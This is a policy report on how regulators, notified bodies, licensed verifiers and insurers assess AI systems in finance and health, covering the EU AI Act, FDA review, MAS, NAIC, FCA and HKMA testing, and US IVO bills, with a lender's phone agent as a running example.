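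A system's status depends on its intended purpose, which the Act takes from the provider's instructions, technical documentation and promotional material, so a sales brochure could change it. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include separate sections on credit scoring and insurance pricing. According to *High risk AI in financial services*, a note on the guidelines by the law firm William Fry, a system with a broad purpose that includes one high-risk function is high-risk as a whole. If the vendor advertised that its agent could also judge whether a caller was able to repay a loan, the whole agent would need an assessment, including the part that tells people the opening hours.

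The vendor might then try to claim an exemption for systems that perform narrow procedural tasks or prepare a decision without materially influencing it. To do so, it would have to document its reasoning and register the agent. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, and judging someone's ability to repay usually involves profiling.

The lender could also bring the agent within the rules by starting to use it to score applicants. The lender would then legally become the provider and have to do the assessment. Under the omnibus, the vendor would have to hand over documentation, disclose known failures and give the lender access for testing, unless it had clearly specified beforehand that customers must not turn the agent into a high-risk system. Many vendors will presumably add such a clause to their contracts.

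Even if the Act covered the agent, passing the assessment wouldn't show that it follows the lender's policy. The vendor would check that the agent keeps logs, that a person can intervene and that its accuracy is adequate for its purpose, but not that it follows the lender's rule on hardship cases, which isn't among the Act's requirements. The vendor must also finish the assessment before it first sells the agent, when it may not yet know of the lender.

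The Act also requires a lender that uses a high-risk system to follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system. Before it first uses a credit-scoring model, the lender must also assess how the model could affect people's fundamental rights and notify the market surveillance authority of the results. These duties address the lender's own conduct more directly than the rest of the Act does, but they don't lead to a certificate either.

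### The new dates and the grace period

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and in August 2027 for products. The omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council blamed late standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities for the delay.

The omnibus also clarified a grace period. If a provider has lawfully sold or installed at least one unit of a system before the rules apply, it can keep selling the same type and model without an assessment until the design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, but systems for private lenders and insurers have no such deadline.

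A lender that puts a scoring model into service on 1 December 2027 could use it for ten years without an assessment under the Act, whereas a competitor that installs a new model two days later would need a full file and a signed declaration. The exemption gives the first lender a reason to leave an ageing model alone, since a redesign to make it fairer could bring it under the rules. Most lenders will eventually have to rebuild their models as borrowers and the economy change, but a simple scorecard can last for years. An agent that runs on a frequently updated language model would probably lose the exemption much sooner, though it is difficult to say when a change is large enough to count.

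### Too few notified bodies

No official count of the notified bodies designated under the AI Act appears to exist, and the number may well be zero. A member state must have a notifying authority before it can designate a notified body. Member states had until August 2025 to name both a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority. By 17 June 2026, nine of the 27 had done so, twelve had partly done so, and six had named neither, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act.

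Team-NB expected that designation procedures could begin in early 2027 if legislators acted swiftly. That would leave about 18 months to designate the bodies and then assess every medical device with high-risk AI. The association predicts bottlenecks towards the deadline and a "failed implementation" for medical devices. Its members would gain from an easier designation process, but experience supports the warning. The EU adopted its current medical-device law in April 2017, but no notified body was designated under it until January 2019. In 2023 the EU had to extend manufacturers' deadlines to 2027 and 2028, partly because there were too few notified bodies.

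The omnibus contains some remedies, and Team-NB seems to have written its warning before legislators settled the details. A body that assesses products under several laws now has to apply only once for designation under the AI Act. Where the product law provides for it, the body can submit one application and go through one examination for both laws. It can also reuse documents from its existing designations.

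Bodies already designated to assess products can assess AI before they are designated under the AI Act if their current designation included a check of certain conditions, such as independence from providers and having enough staff who understand AI. They must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028.

The legislators were less clear about what happens after that date. The article only sets a deadline for applying, but the recital that explains it describes the interim power as lasting 18 months from July 2026, which would end it on the day of the deadline. If the recital is right, a body that applied on the last day could be unable to assess AI systems about six months later, when the rules for AI in products begin and manufacturers need it. A recital can't override an article, so the interim power probably continues while an application is pending, but it would help if the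 Commission confirmed this.

Each designation will also cover only specific kinds of AI. A new annex to the Act sets out codes for products, biometric uses and technologies, and a notified body has to show it is competent in each one it applies for. To assess the tumour-finding software, for instance, a body would need the code for medical devices and probably the one for systems that process images and video. Generative AI has its own code, and agentic AI falls under "emerging" technologies. Credit scoring and insurance pricing have no code because notified bodies don't assess them.

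### The AI Office as the notified body's client

The omnibus gave the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that already oversees general-purpose models, sole responsibility for supervising an AI system when the same company or corporate group developed both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. The office also supervises AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. Other authorities still supervise AI in products covered by Annex I, even when its provider also made the model, and financial institutions' own systems that their supervisors oversee.

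The AI Office is also responsible for any outside assessment that a system under its supervision needs before sale. This should mostly concern biometric systems, since the Act requires outside assessment only for those and for products. The provider applies to the Commission, which must entrust the work to a notified body. The body acts on the Commission's behalf, but the provider pays it directly.

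Under the ordinary procedure, the provider chooses and pays the body. Here the Commission apparently chooses the body and can immediately withdraw the work if it performs badly. A notified body that reports a fault should therefore have less reason to fear losing future business, although its fee still comes from the company it assesses. The Gujarat experiment went further and took both the choice and the payment away from the factories. The regulation doesn't specify how the Commission should select a body. If it simply accepted the provider's suggestion, most of the benefit would disappear.

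The phone agent runs on its vendor's own model. If that is a general-purpose model, the AI Office supervises the vendor under the Act, while national authorities still supervise the lender, which only uses the agent. A national authority that suspects the vendor of breaking the rules can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

A shortage of staff may be the main constraint. In July, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people. The omnibus includes a promise of adequate resources for the AI Office, but subject to the EU's normal budget procedure.

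### What financial supervisors do under the Act

According to the European Commission's *Article 74*, the national authority that supervises a financial firm is also the market surveillance authority for the high-risk AI systems that the firm sells or uses in direct connection with its financial services. A lender's financial supervisor would therefore oversee its credit model. A tool that screens the lender's job applicants is also high-risk, but another authority would oversee it because it has no direct connection with lending.

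The supervisor doesn't approve a credit model before the lender uses it. Afterwards, it can demand the documentation, the training data and, in some cases, the source code. If the model breaks the rules, the supervisor can require the provider to correct it or take it off the market. Member states may choose a different authority as long as they ensure coordination. The Future of Life Institute reports that the Netherlands has proposed ten sectoral authorities, including its central bank and financial markets regulator.

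The arrangement makes sense because these supervisors already examine how lenders make credit decisions. One of the Act's recitals, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, allows them to build the new checks into their existing supervision. Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services* reports that the European Banking Authority compared the Act with banking law and found that banking law already addresses key requirements for credit scoring.

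This arrangement works less well for the largest banks in the euro area. The European Central Bank supervises them directly, including their technology risks, but Article 74 gives oversight of their AI systems to national authorities. In an opinion on the omnibus, the ECB (2026) said that close coordination and information exchange between the two were essential. According to the consultancy iason, the ECB's position is that market surveillance authorities, not the prudential supervisors who oversee banks' financial soundness, are responsible for conformity assessment, enforcement and identifying breaches. The ECB also wanted an explicit legal basis for sharing information in both directions. Without good cooperation, one authority could find that a bank's credit model had poor training data while the other was relying on the same model's results.

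### Self-assessment or a paid outsider

Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the Act for entrusting assessments to private "notified bodies" that have contracts with the providers. This conflict of interest resembles that of company auditors. The Act partly limits the problem by barring notified bodies from advising on high-risk systems, normally requiring them to have liability insurance, and having a public authority monitor them, with the power to withdraw their designation. But it doesn't require anyone to repeat a random sample of their assessments, as engineers did in Gujarat.

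Under the Act, providers of credit scoring and insurance pricing systems assess their own compliance through internal control. Someone who distrusts a notified body because the provider pays it has even more reason to distrust the provider's own assessment. That criticism is a good argument for letting a public authority choose the assessor, as the AI Office may do, rather than for relying on internal control.

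The best defence of internal control is practical. Legislators limited outside assessment at first because, according to the Act's recitals, existing certifiers knew about product safety and many of AI's risks are of a different kind. An engineer who can tell whether a lift is safe has no particular skill in judging whether a credit model treats divorced women unfairly. Outside assessment could also take too long. If European lenders and insurers needed 2,000 models assessed, and ten notified bodies could each handle 40 a year, the last model would wait five years, and most of the earlier ones would have changed by then. Banks also employ model validators, whose work a supervisor can ask to see.

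All of this relies on somebody inspecting the provider's files later. The Act sets the maximum fine for a provider that neglects its duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A vendor of credit models with €10 million in turnover therefore risks a fine of at most €300,000. If it thinks the chance of an inspection is 5%, the expected fine is at most €15,000, which is probably less than a thorough assessment costs. An order to withdraw the model would hurt the vendor more, but that also depends on an inspection.

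Firms' own checks may not be enough. Linklaters reports that the ECB found only a few firms that effectively applied data management standards and adapted them to AI models. Data quality is one of the Act's central requirements, so many self-assessments could be weak on it. New York's weak enforcement of its law on hiring tools suggests that a supervisor needs trained staff as well as legal powers.

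Article 43 allows the Commission to extend notified-body assessment to credit scoring, insurance pricing and the other uses in Annex III without a new law. The Commission must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity to take on the work. Financial supervisors could provide evidence on internal control by re-examining a random sample of self-assessed credit models and publishing how many fell short. Capacity is a harder problem, because notified bodies have little reason to hire experts in credit models until the law requires them to assess such models. The Commission would probably have to announce an extension several years ahead and add the missing code to give the bodies time to prepare.

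## Testing by financial, insurance and health regulators

Supervisors can carry out assessments themselves instead of leaving them to firms and notified bodies. They can require firms to get supervisory approval before using an AI system, examine a firm's controls, run or observe tests, or investigate after something has gone wrong. Each of these already happens somewhere, but only prior approval gives a firm permission to use its system.

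| What the supervisor does | Working examples | What the firm hands over | Who tests the AI | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves before use | US review of AI medical devices | Test results, design, instructions | The manufacturer | Permission to sell |
| Examines controls | Singapore's AI guidelines; US insurance commissioners' questionnaire | Lists of AI systems, policies, test records | The firm | Supervisory findings |
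| Runs or observes tests | UK AI Live Testing; Hong Kong's sandbox; bank stress tests | A system close to launch, or results from a set scenario | Usually the firm, with help or checks from the regulator | Advice or comparable results |
| Investigates after harm | New York's inquiry into the Apple Card | Whatever the regulator demands | The regulator | A report, sometimes a penalty |

The firm does most of the testing in the first three rows, so even a strict regulator usually judges evidence that someone else produced.

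### How the FDA decides that an AI device can be sold

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including AI software that reads scans. Most manufacturers use a route called 510(k), in which they show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk goes through De Novo review. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, for which the manufacturer must provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. By mid-2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices, well over 90% of them through 510(k).

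IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised through its De Novo pathway in April 2018, shows how good the evidence can be. The software examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, and no doctor has to interpret the images. Before the trial, its developers committed to detecting more than 85% of patients with the disease and clearing more than 82.5% of those without it. In the trial, which had 900 patients at ten primary care sites, the software detected 87.2% and cleared 90.7%.

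Few AI devices have had a trial like this. In 2021 Eric Wu and colleagues looked at the public summaries for 130 AI devices and found that 126 had only retrospective studies, which use existing data. For 93 devices, the summaries reported no evaluation at more than one site, although a tool that works in one hospital may fail in another, as Epic's sepsis model did. FDA reviewers can demand more evidence, but they don't normally test the software themselves. A 2025 study by a team that included Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University found that 60 of 950 AI devices had been recalled, with about 43% of the recalls coming within a year of authorisation.

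The three routes also lead to different legal results. Only the most demanding route ends in approval in the strict sense. A device that passes 510(k) is "cleared", and under FDA rules, a manufacturer that implies clearance means official approval is misbranding the device.

A bank supervisor could copy the IDx-DR trial to test the lender's identity rule, because an early disclosure is easy to recognise and the supervisor could set a maximum rate in advance. It would need an agreed reference standard before it could test the hardship rule the same way. In the eye trial, specialists at a separate reading centre provided that standard by grading every patient's images on an established scale. No such scale exists for deciding whether a caller who says money is tight should speak to a person.

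### Singapore's guidelines for every kind of AI

A supervisor that examines controls asks whether the firm has defined what a hardship case is and who is responsible for that definition, without needing to define it itself.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, reviewed major banks' use of AI in 2024 and based its draft guidelines on the results, according to Fintech News Singapore. It issued the final version on 7 October 2026. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that the guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all AI technologies. Firms must specify who is accountable for AI risks, manage those risks throughout a system's life, and control the risks of third-party AI. They can adjust how much they do according to the risk.

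The guidelines take effect in two stages, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The parts on oversight and risk-management systems start in October 2027, and those on life-cycle controls and staff capability follow a year later. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) adds that firms are accountable for AI in the services they deliver even if someone else developed or operates it. A Singaporean lender would therefore still be accountable if a vendor's AI leaked a customer's account balance.

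Singapore's guidelines cover much more than SR 26-2, the American guidance that leaves out agentic AI. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* that MAS plans to consult in 2027 on what further guidance on AI agents would be useful.

None of this amounts to approval. A firm that disregards MAS guidelines commits no offence, though MAS can consider that when assessing the firm's risk. Because firms may tailor their approach, two lenders could accept quite different rates of missed hardship cases and both have reasonable documentation.

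### What American insurance commissioners ask

State commissioners regulate American insurers and coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). They have written a set of questions about AI to use when they examine insurers, called the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. They changed the name from the AI Systems Evaluation Tool to reduce confusion about its purpose. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*, the supplement isn't a certification programme, a rating system or a new law.

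The September 2026 draft, which NAIC (2026) published with its meeting papers, has four parts. In Exhibit A, the insurer reports how many AI systems it uses in each area of its business, from marketing to reinsurance, with separate counts for generative and agentic models. Exhibit B covers governance, and the insurer cites the document and page number where each policy appears. In Exhibit C, the insurer gives details of high-risk models, including the version, how it validated the model, the date of the last test and any action regulators have taken concerning the model. Exhibit D lists 25 types of data, such as driving behaviour and voice analysis, and the insurer states where it gets them.

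A regulator can stop after Exhibit A if an insurer makes little use of AI. This saves work, but the insurer has a lot of influence over the answers because it sets the criteria for calling a model high-risk, and the regulator may accept its threshold for what is financially material. To limit this influence, the draft includes requests for an explanation of the threshold and a list of models with their risk before any controls. These could help an examiner notice a claims model that the insurer had classed as low-risk.

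The draft's definition of an "adverse consumer outcome" covers only decisions that violate standards the insurance department enforces. If an insurer's phone agent broke the company's own rule about offering payment plans, and no insurance standard required the offer, the violation wouldn't count. A violation of the lender's hardship rule would be excluded for the same reason.

Twelve states started the NAIC's AI evaluation pilot in March 2026 and planned to run it through September. Some used its questions in examinations they had already scheduled, while others sent them as a separate questionnaire. Hilton reports in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that regulators had expected ten insurers to take part and that trade groups criticised the project heavily. Foley & Lardner warned insurers in *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* (2026)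 that some states might require them to answer, and that confidentiality would depend on each state's examination powers.

The lessons published so far concern NAIC's questions, not the insurers' AI. After feedback, NAIC clarified what it meant by materiality, risk assessment and direct consumer impact, and distinguished AI systems from the models inside them. It also added questions about explainability and about how insurers oversee vendors' models. Because these matters are basic, it was sensible to find the problems with a few companies first. NAIC planned to consider a final version at its autumn meeting, which *NAIC Advances Capital, Solvency Measures at Summer Meeting* (2026) lists for 14–17 November in Dallas.

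In August, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, gave the commissioners a good test of whether controls are real: an insurer should be able to produce a case in which a person challenged the AI's result and changed it. Imsirovic said a monitoring dashboard that never changes anything is weak evidence. When asked about governance, insurers most consistently answered that a human is in the loop, but Imsirovic had seen little documentation of this. Examiners can insist on seeing it, whereas a rating agency mostly has to rely on what companies offer.

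### Watching systems in use: the UK and Hong Kong

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat customers, runs a service called AI Live Testing, through which it works with firms while they try out nearly ready AI systems on the market. Towers (2026), who heads the FCA's data science unit, presents the service as a way out of "POC paralysis", in which a firm's proof of concept never reaches customers.

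FCA staff and Advai, a London company that specialises in automated AI assurance, help each firm that joins work out how to evaluate its system, manage the risks and monitor it, the FCA explains. The firm then tests the system in real conditions. Seven firms joined in October 2025, including NatWest, Monzo, Santander and the lender Gain Credit, according to Financial Planning Today's *FCA selects more firms for AI live testing*. The second group has eight firms, including Barclays, UBS and the credit bureau Experian (Investment International's *FCA selects firms for second cohort to live test AI applications* lists all eight). Scottish Widows, part of Lloyds, is in both groups. The second group's systems include AI agents, and its tests began in April 2026 and should finish by the end of the year, according to The Paypers' *FCA selects second cohort for AI Live Testing programme* (2026).

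The firms get advice and stay responsible for what they launch. Everyone else has to wait for the FCA's report on good and poor practice, promised for later in 2026 (FCA (2026)), and for an evaluation of the service, which FCA's *FS25/5* (2025) schedules for the first quarter of 2027. The evaluation would be most useful if it compared how often the systems failed with real customers and how often they failed in the firms' own earlier tests. Few outside certifiers could make that comparison. However, the firms volunteered and the FCA chose among them, so they are probably more careful than average.

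Banks in Hong Kong can test generative AI before launch in a "sandbox" that their supervisor, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), opened in 2024 with Cyberport, a government-owned technology park. Banks run their trials on a dedicated platform at Cyberport's supercomputing centre. The second round had 27 projects from 20 banks, with 14 technology partners, and its trials began in early 2026, according to the Digital Policy Office's *Accelerating AI innovation*.

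In March 2026 the securities, insurance and pension regulators joined an enlarged version, the GenA.I. Sandbox++, which gives participants free computing time. The four regulators chose 36 projects from nearly 100 proposals, involving 30 financial institutions and 27 technology partners, according to The Standard's *Hong Kong unveils first cohort of GenAI Sandbox* (2026). The Hong Kong government said technical trials would begin later in the year.

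The HKMA wanted the second round to explore what it calls "A.I. versus A.I." It encouraged banks to use AI in their second line of defence (risk and compliance staff) and third line (internal auditors) (HKMA, 2025). In some projects, one AI system checks the quality of another's output. This could make it affordable to review every call, but the bank would need to plant some violations to measure how many the checker misses.

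MPFA (2026), the pension regulator, told its firms that the earlier rounds had shown AI's significant potential in efficiency, risk management and customer engagement. That may well be true, but a bank deciding whether to let an AI system check its phone agent needs to know the error rates.

### One test for every firm

Live tests and sandboxes cover a few systems, and each system gets its own test. Bank supervisors have experience giving dozens of firms the same test. Since the 2008 financial crisis, they have run stress tests that estimate how much each bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession.

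The European bank stress test divides the work in a way that could suit AI. The European Banking Authority publishes a common scenario, with figures for unemployment, house prices and other conditions, and rules for applying it. Each bank then runs its own models on its own loans, and supervisors challenge any results that look too good. In 2025 the test covered 64 banks, which would have lost a combined €547 billion in the adverse scenario. The authority published each bank's results without setting a pass mark, and supervisors used the results when deciding how much capital the bank should hold.

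A supervisor could similarly script 300 phone calls and have every lender run them through its own agent. The supervisor wouldn't need to understand each lender's software, and the comparison would be informative even without a limit on errors. If most agents missed 2% of hardship cases and one missed 15%, the supervisor would know which lender to visit. Lenders would have to hand over the logs as well as the scores so that the supervisor could regrade a sample.

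Banks have learned to do better in stress tests without becoming safer. Friederike Niepmann and Viktors Stebunovs compared the European tests of 2014 and 2016, estimating how the 2016 scenario would have changed each bank's projected credit losses if its models had stayed the same. Model changes reduced projected losses most at the banks facing the largest increases. Investors seem to have been fooled, since share prices rose more at banks whose projected losses had fallen because of model changes.

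Passing a known test is also weak evidence that a firm is safe from dangers the test leaves out. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed the European test, which measured capital, in July 2011, but it ran out of funding and needed a government rescue that October.

The US Federal Reserve makes it harder for banks to adapt to its stress tests by running its own models on their data. For years it kept much of the detail secret, partly so that banks couldn't tailor their portfolios to the models. Banks objected that they had to meet capital requirements they couldn't predict, and sued in December 2024. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish the models and take comments on its scenarios every year.

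Both sides have a point, and a supervisor testing AI agents could address most of their concerns. It could publish the rules, the grading method and sample calls so that lenders know what it expects, then test agents on a mix of new calls written for each round and some of the published ones. An agent that broke the identity rule in 0.5% of published calls and 4% of new ones would probably have been tuned to the test, and the gap would show how much the results on published calls understated how often it breaks the rule.

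### Investigating after the damage

New York's inquiry into the Apple Card shows what a regulator can do after a public complaint. In November 2019 a well-known software developer complained online that the card's issuer, Goldman Sachs, had offered him 20 times his wife's credit limit. The state's Department of Financial Services demanded the bank's records, interviewed witnesses and analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from New York. It reported in March 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination, though it criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency.

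A paid auditor could hardly have assembled that evidence, and the finding was more believable because the regulator had nothing to gain from it. But the inquiry took 16 months and began with one person who had a large audience. It also examined only whether past decisions were discriminatory, so its result wasn't an approval.

A second Apple Card case is closer to the phone agent's problems, although it involved ordinary software. Customers who disputed a charge in Apple's app had to complete an extra form that Apple had added in 2020. If they didn't, Apple often failed to pass the dispute on to Goldman Sachs, and tens of thousands of disputes went missing this way. In October 2024 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered the two companies to pay more than $89 million for this and other failures.

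Those customers noticed because they were still being charged. Lost hardship cases would give a supervisor far fewer complaints to investigate.

### When a public body should do the testing

No supervisor can test everything, so each has to decide which assessments to do itself. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues looked for a rule for this decision in nine existing regimes, including aviation safety, cybersecurity at nuclear plants, medical software, radio devices and company accounts. They scored each regime on its risks, its market and how much of the auditing a public body does. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where the risks were more critical and a few firms dominated the market. The researchers derived three steps from this pattern.

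1. Decide how critical the audit is. This depends on how severe and how uncertain the risks are, what it costs to verify a firm's claims, and how sensitive the information is. A critical audit needs a public body or an auditor that a public body appoints. An auditor chosen by the firm is acceptable only if people understand the risks well and the test is standardised.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently. A large number of audits with little sensitive information favours private auditors.
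3. Choose the type of auditor whose strengths fit the first two answers.

For companies that develop the most capable AI models, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests that need access to a model's internals. They would have private firms, under public oversight, audit governance and run tests that only query the model.

The lender's agent gives a split answer.

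| | Identity rule | Hardship rule |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from a failure | Possible theft from a customer | Lost help for a borrower, often unnoticed |
| Is the risk well understood? | Yes | Partly; assessors disagree about which calls count |
| Cost of checking | Low; a program can search the logs | High; people have to read calls |
| Sensitivity of the information | Confidential account data | Confidential, and often personal |
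| Assessor the steps point to | A private auditor under public oversight, once the test is standardised | An auditor appointed by the supervisor, until the criteria are settled |

Neither rule requires the supervisor's own staff to make the test calls. The second step is a strong reason not to use a public body in a market with thousands of lenders. The hardship rule still needs more public involvement, even though a leaked balance sounds more serious, because an auditor chosen by the lender could always defend a lenient reading of the rule.

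This applies the framework beyond its original purpose, since Stein and colleagues excluded audits of products built on AI models. They describe who audits in each regime but don't measure whether the audits work. They assume that a regime performs well when the auditor suits the task. Aviation is a reason for caution, because they class it as an industry where the public body is highly involved, yet Boeing's own employees did most of the checking on the 737 MAX.

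### What supervisors have that auditors lack

A supervisor can order a lender to hand over its call logs, and the lender can't switch to a more lenient supervisor. The supervisor also oversees many firms. If five lenders use the same vendor's agent and all report the same lost handoff, the supervisor can spot the pattern, while each lender's auditor would see only an isolated case.

Even so, some regulators do have something like clients. The FDA charges manufacturers a fee for each review, about $26,000 for a 510(k) application in the 2026 financial year. The fee does little harm because it doesn't depend on the result, and a rejected manufacturer can't go to a competing agency. American banks have more choice, since they can change their main supervisor by switching between state and federal charters.

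State and federal supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule. In 2014, Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi used this rotation to compare how strict the two are. Federal examiners downgraded the same banks about twice as often as state examiners did. Banks also failed more often in states whose examiners were more lenient relative to the federal ones. The researchers link the gap to the different weight that supervisors give to local economic conditions and, to some extent, to differences in their resources. They found no support for the claim that state supervisors were lenient out of self-interest, for example to get jobs at banks later. Public assessors can therefore be lenient too, but rotation exposed the lenient ones, much as the re-checks did in Gujarat.

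Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees, can begin with good intentions. Towers writes that building trust is integral to speeding up AI adoption in British finance, and Hong Kong's regulators provide free computing for the same purpose. Officials who have spent six months helping a bank launch its agent might be slow to conclude a year later that it should never have gone live. The obvious safeguard is to have different people examine the agent later.

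### Staff and speed

Stein and colleagues estimate, as a rough first approximation, that a public body closely involved in auditing advanced AI would need hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU. Many would have to be specialists, as are more than 70% of the members of the FDA's auditing teams. A body that only oversees private auditors can manage with fewer people and more generalists.

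A bank supervisor faces the same choice. It might oversee 500 lenders, each with one AI agent, and need two specialists for three weeks to test each agent properly. Testing every agent once a year would take 3,000 weeks of work, or about 67 full-time specialists. Testing them every quarter, to keep up with new versions, would take about 267 specialists. Re-checking a random tenth of the lenders' own audits once a year would take seven, even if each re-check were a full new test.

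Governments can also cut staff faster than they can train replacements. In February 2025 the Trump administration dismissed FDA employees, including reviewers of AI devices, and within days asked some of them to return.

The FDA aims to decide on most 510(k) applications within 90 days, not counting days spent waiting for the manufacturer. That is quick for a regulator, but too slow for an agent that changes every month. The FDA can approve some planned changes in advance, but only if the manufacturer can describe them.

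A system's abilities can change even when the model doesn't. Imsirovic told the insurance commissioners that when the UK's AI Security Institute gave models ten times as much computing power for simulated cyberattacks, their performance improved by 59% without retraining. A supervisor that had approved the model would have had no reason to review the system again, unless its approval also covered the tools, permissions and computing power around the model.

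Finding a fault quickly also does little good if the supervisor doesn't act on it. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open findings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that supervisors had seen many of the problems but hadn't forced the bank to fix them fast enough.

### When approval protects the firm

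Official approval can leave injured people worse off. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court ruled that patients generally can't sue under state law over the safety of a device that has gone through the FDA's full premarket approval. In 1996, it had allowed such claims over a device cleared through the FDA's 510(k) process. These rulings rest on medical device law, so a bank supervisor's approval of a phone agent wouldn't automatically have the same effect. But a lender in court would surely cite the approval, and the supervisor would have to choose between defending its decision and admitting that it had missed something.

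Financial supervisors give advice and findings rather than certificates, partly because they want firms to remain fully responsible. But most findings stay confidential, so customers and other lenders learn very little from this work.

A supervisor could publish its test results without approving anything. For example, it could report that in March, version 4.2 of a lender's phone agent disclosed account data too early in 2 of 1,000 staged calls. Customers, competitors and courts could use that result, but the lender would still decide whether to keep using the agent for calls and would be responsible for that decision.

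## Licensed verifiers, mandated audits and insurers

A supervisor that can't test every agent has to rely on outside assessors, and the firms they assess normally choose and pay them. A government could license the assessors, so that lenient ones risk losing their whole business. It could make audits compulsory and require firms to publish the findings. Or it could require firms to buy insurance, so that insurers lose their own money if they misjudge a system. American lawmakers tried the first two in 2026, mostly targeting developers of the most capable AI models.

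### Competing private regulators

In 2019 Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. The government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private companies to achieve them. Every AI developer would have to hire one of these companies, which would write detailed rules and check that the developer followed them. The companies would compete for clients by finding cheaper or better methods. The government would monitor the results and revoke the licence of any company whose clients missed the target.

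LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises the idea but also explains its appeal. Legislators understand the most capable models less well than the developers do, and rules fixed in advance can't keep pace with the technology.

A bank supervisor might limit phone agents to one early disclosure of account data per 1,000 calls. One licensed verifier could test the agents with staged calls, while another searched the logs of real calls. The supervisor would only have to judge whether the agents that each verifier passed stayed within the limit, not the verifiers' methods.

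### What legislators kept of the idea

Recent American bills call the private companies independent verification organisations, or IVOs. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes closest to the original plan. It would require the largest developers to hire an IVO licensed by a new Commerce Department official. A model's expected benefits would have to outweigh its risk of catastrophe. The IVO could see unredacted records and would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months.

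The official would have to revoke an IVO's licence if a model the IVO had verified failed to meet the standard, unless the IVO could show that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't make. A written warning would therefore be an IVO's best protection, whereas auditors often have a financial reason to leave one out.

California and Connecticut adopted less of the idea. California's law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to decide how IVOs qualify and lose their status, but sets no outcome that AI systems must achieve. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). In Connecticut's pilot programme, each IVO proposes its own definition of acceptable risk and a way to measure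 it, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's April analysis of the bill, *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026).

| | FRONTIER Act (Congress) | SB 813 (California) | SB 5 pilot (Connecticut) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must hire an IVO | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who defines acceptable risk | Congress, in general terms | Nobody; IVOs propose their own metrics and methods | The IVO, with state approval |
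| What a firm gains | It meets a legal duty | A court may consider the audit | A court may consider the certificate in some private suits |
| Where it stands | In House committees since July 2026 | Signed on 9 September 2026 | Signed in May 2026; runs from July 2027 to June 2030 |

California's law covers any AI system, so an IVO could assess the lender's phone agent. The audit would examine the controls the lender needs to comply with state law. Those might include the identity check, but probably not the hardship rule, which is the lender's own policy.

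### What a certificate is worth in court

A voluntary scheme has to give firms a reason to join. The policy writer Dean Ball proposed the largest reward, summarised in *Liability for Misuse of Models*. A developer that met a licensed body's standards would be protected from lawsuits over what customers did with its models. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes IVOs, wanted a weaker benefit. According to Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers*, certification would create a rebuttable presumption that a company had taken heightened care, which an injured person would have to overcome to win a lawsuit.

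LawAI reports that an earlier version of California's bill offered a shield from liability. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim for harm. In Connecticut's narrower pilot, a firm can use its certificate only against private claims for personal injury or property damage, and not if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or ignored a fix that the IVO required. The certificate has no effect when the attorney general sues. If the lender's agent leaked a balance and a thief emptied the account, a court might not treat the stolen money as property damage, in which case the certificate would not protect the lender.

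CDT warns that badly designed assessment could protect AI companies more than people. A full liability shield carries that risk, because a customer would bear the loss even if the certificate was wrong. By contrast, BSA (2026), a software industry association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, argued that firms would feel obliged to buy audits in self-defence if courts could consider them under California's bill. That seems tolerable, since a lender that had its agent tested should be able to tell a jury so. BSA's other complaint, that the bill set few minimum qualifications for IVOs, is stronger, though the agency can still add some.

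### Will verifiers compete to be lenient?

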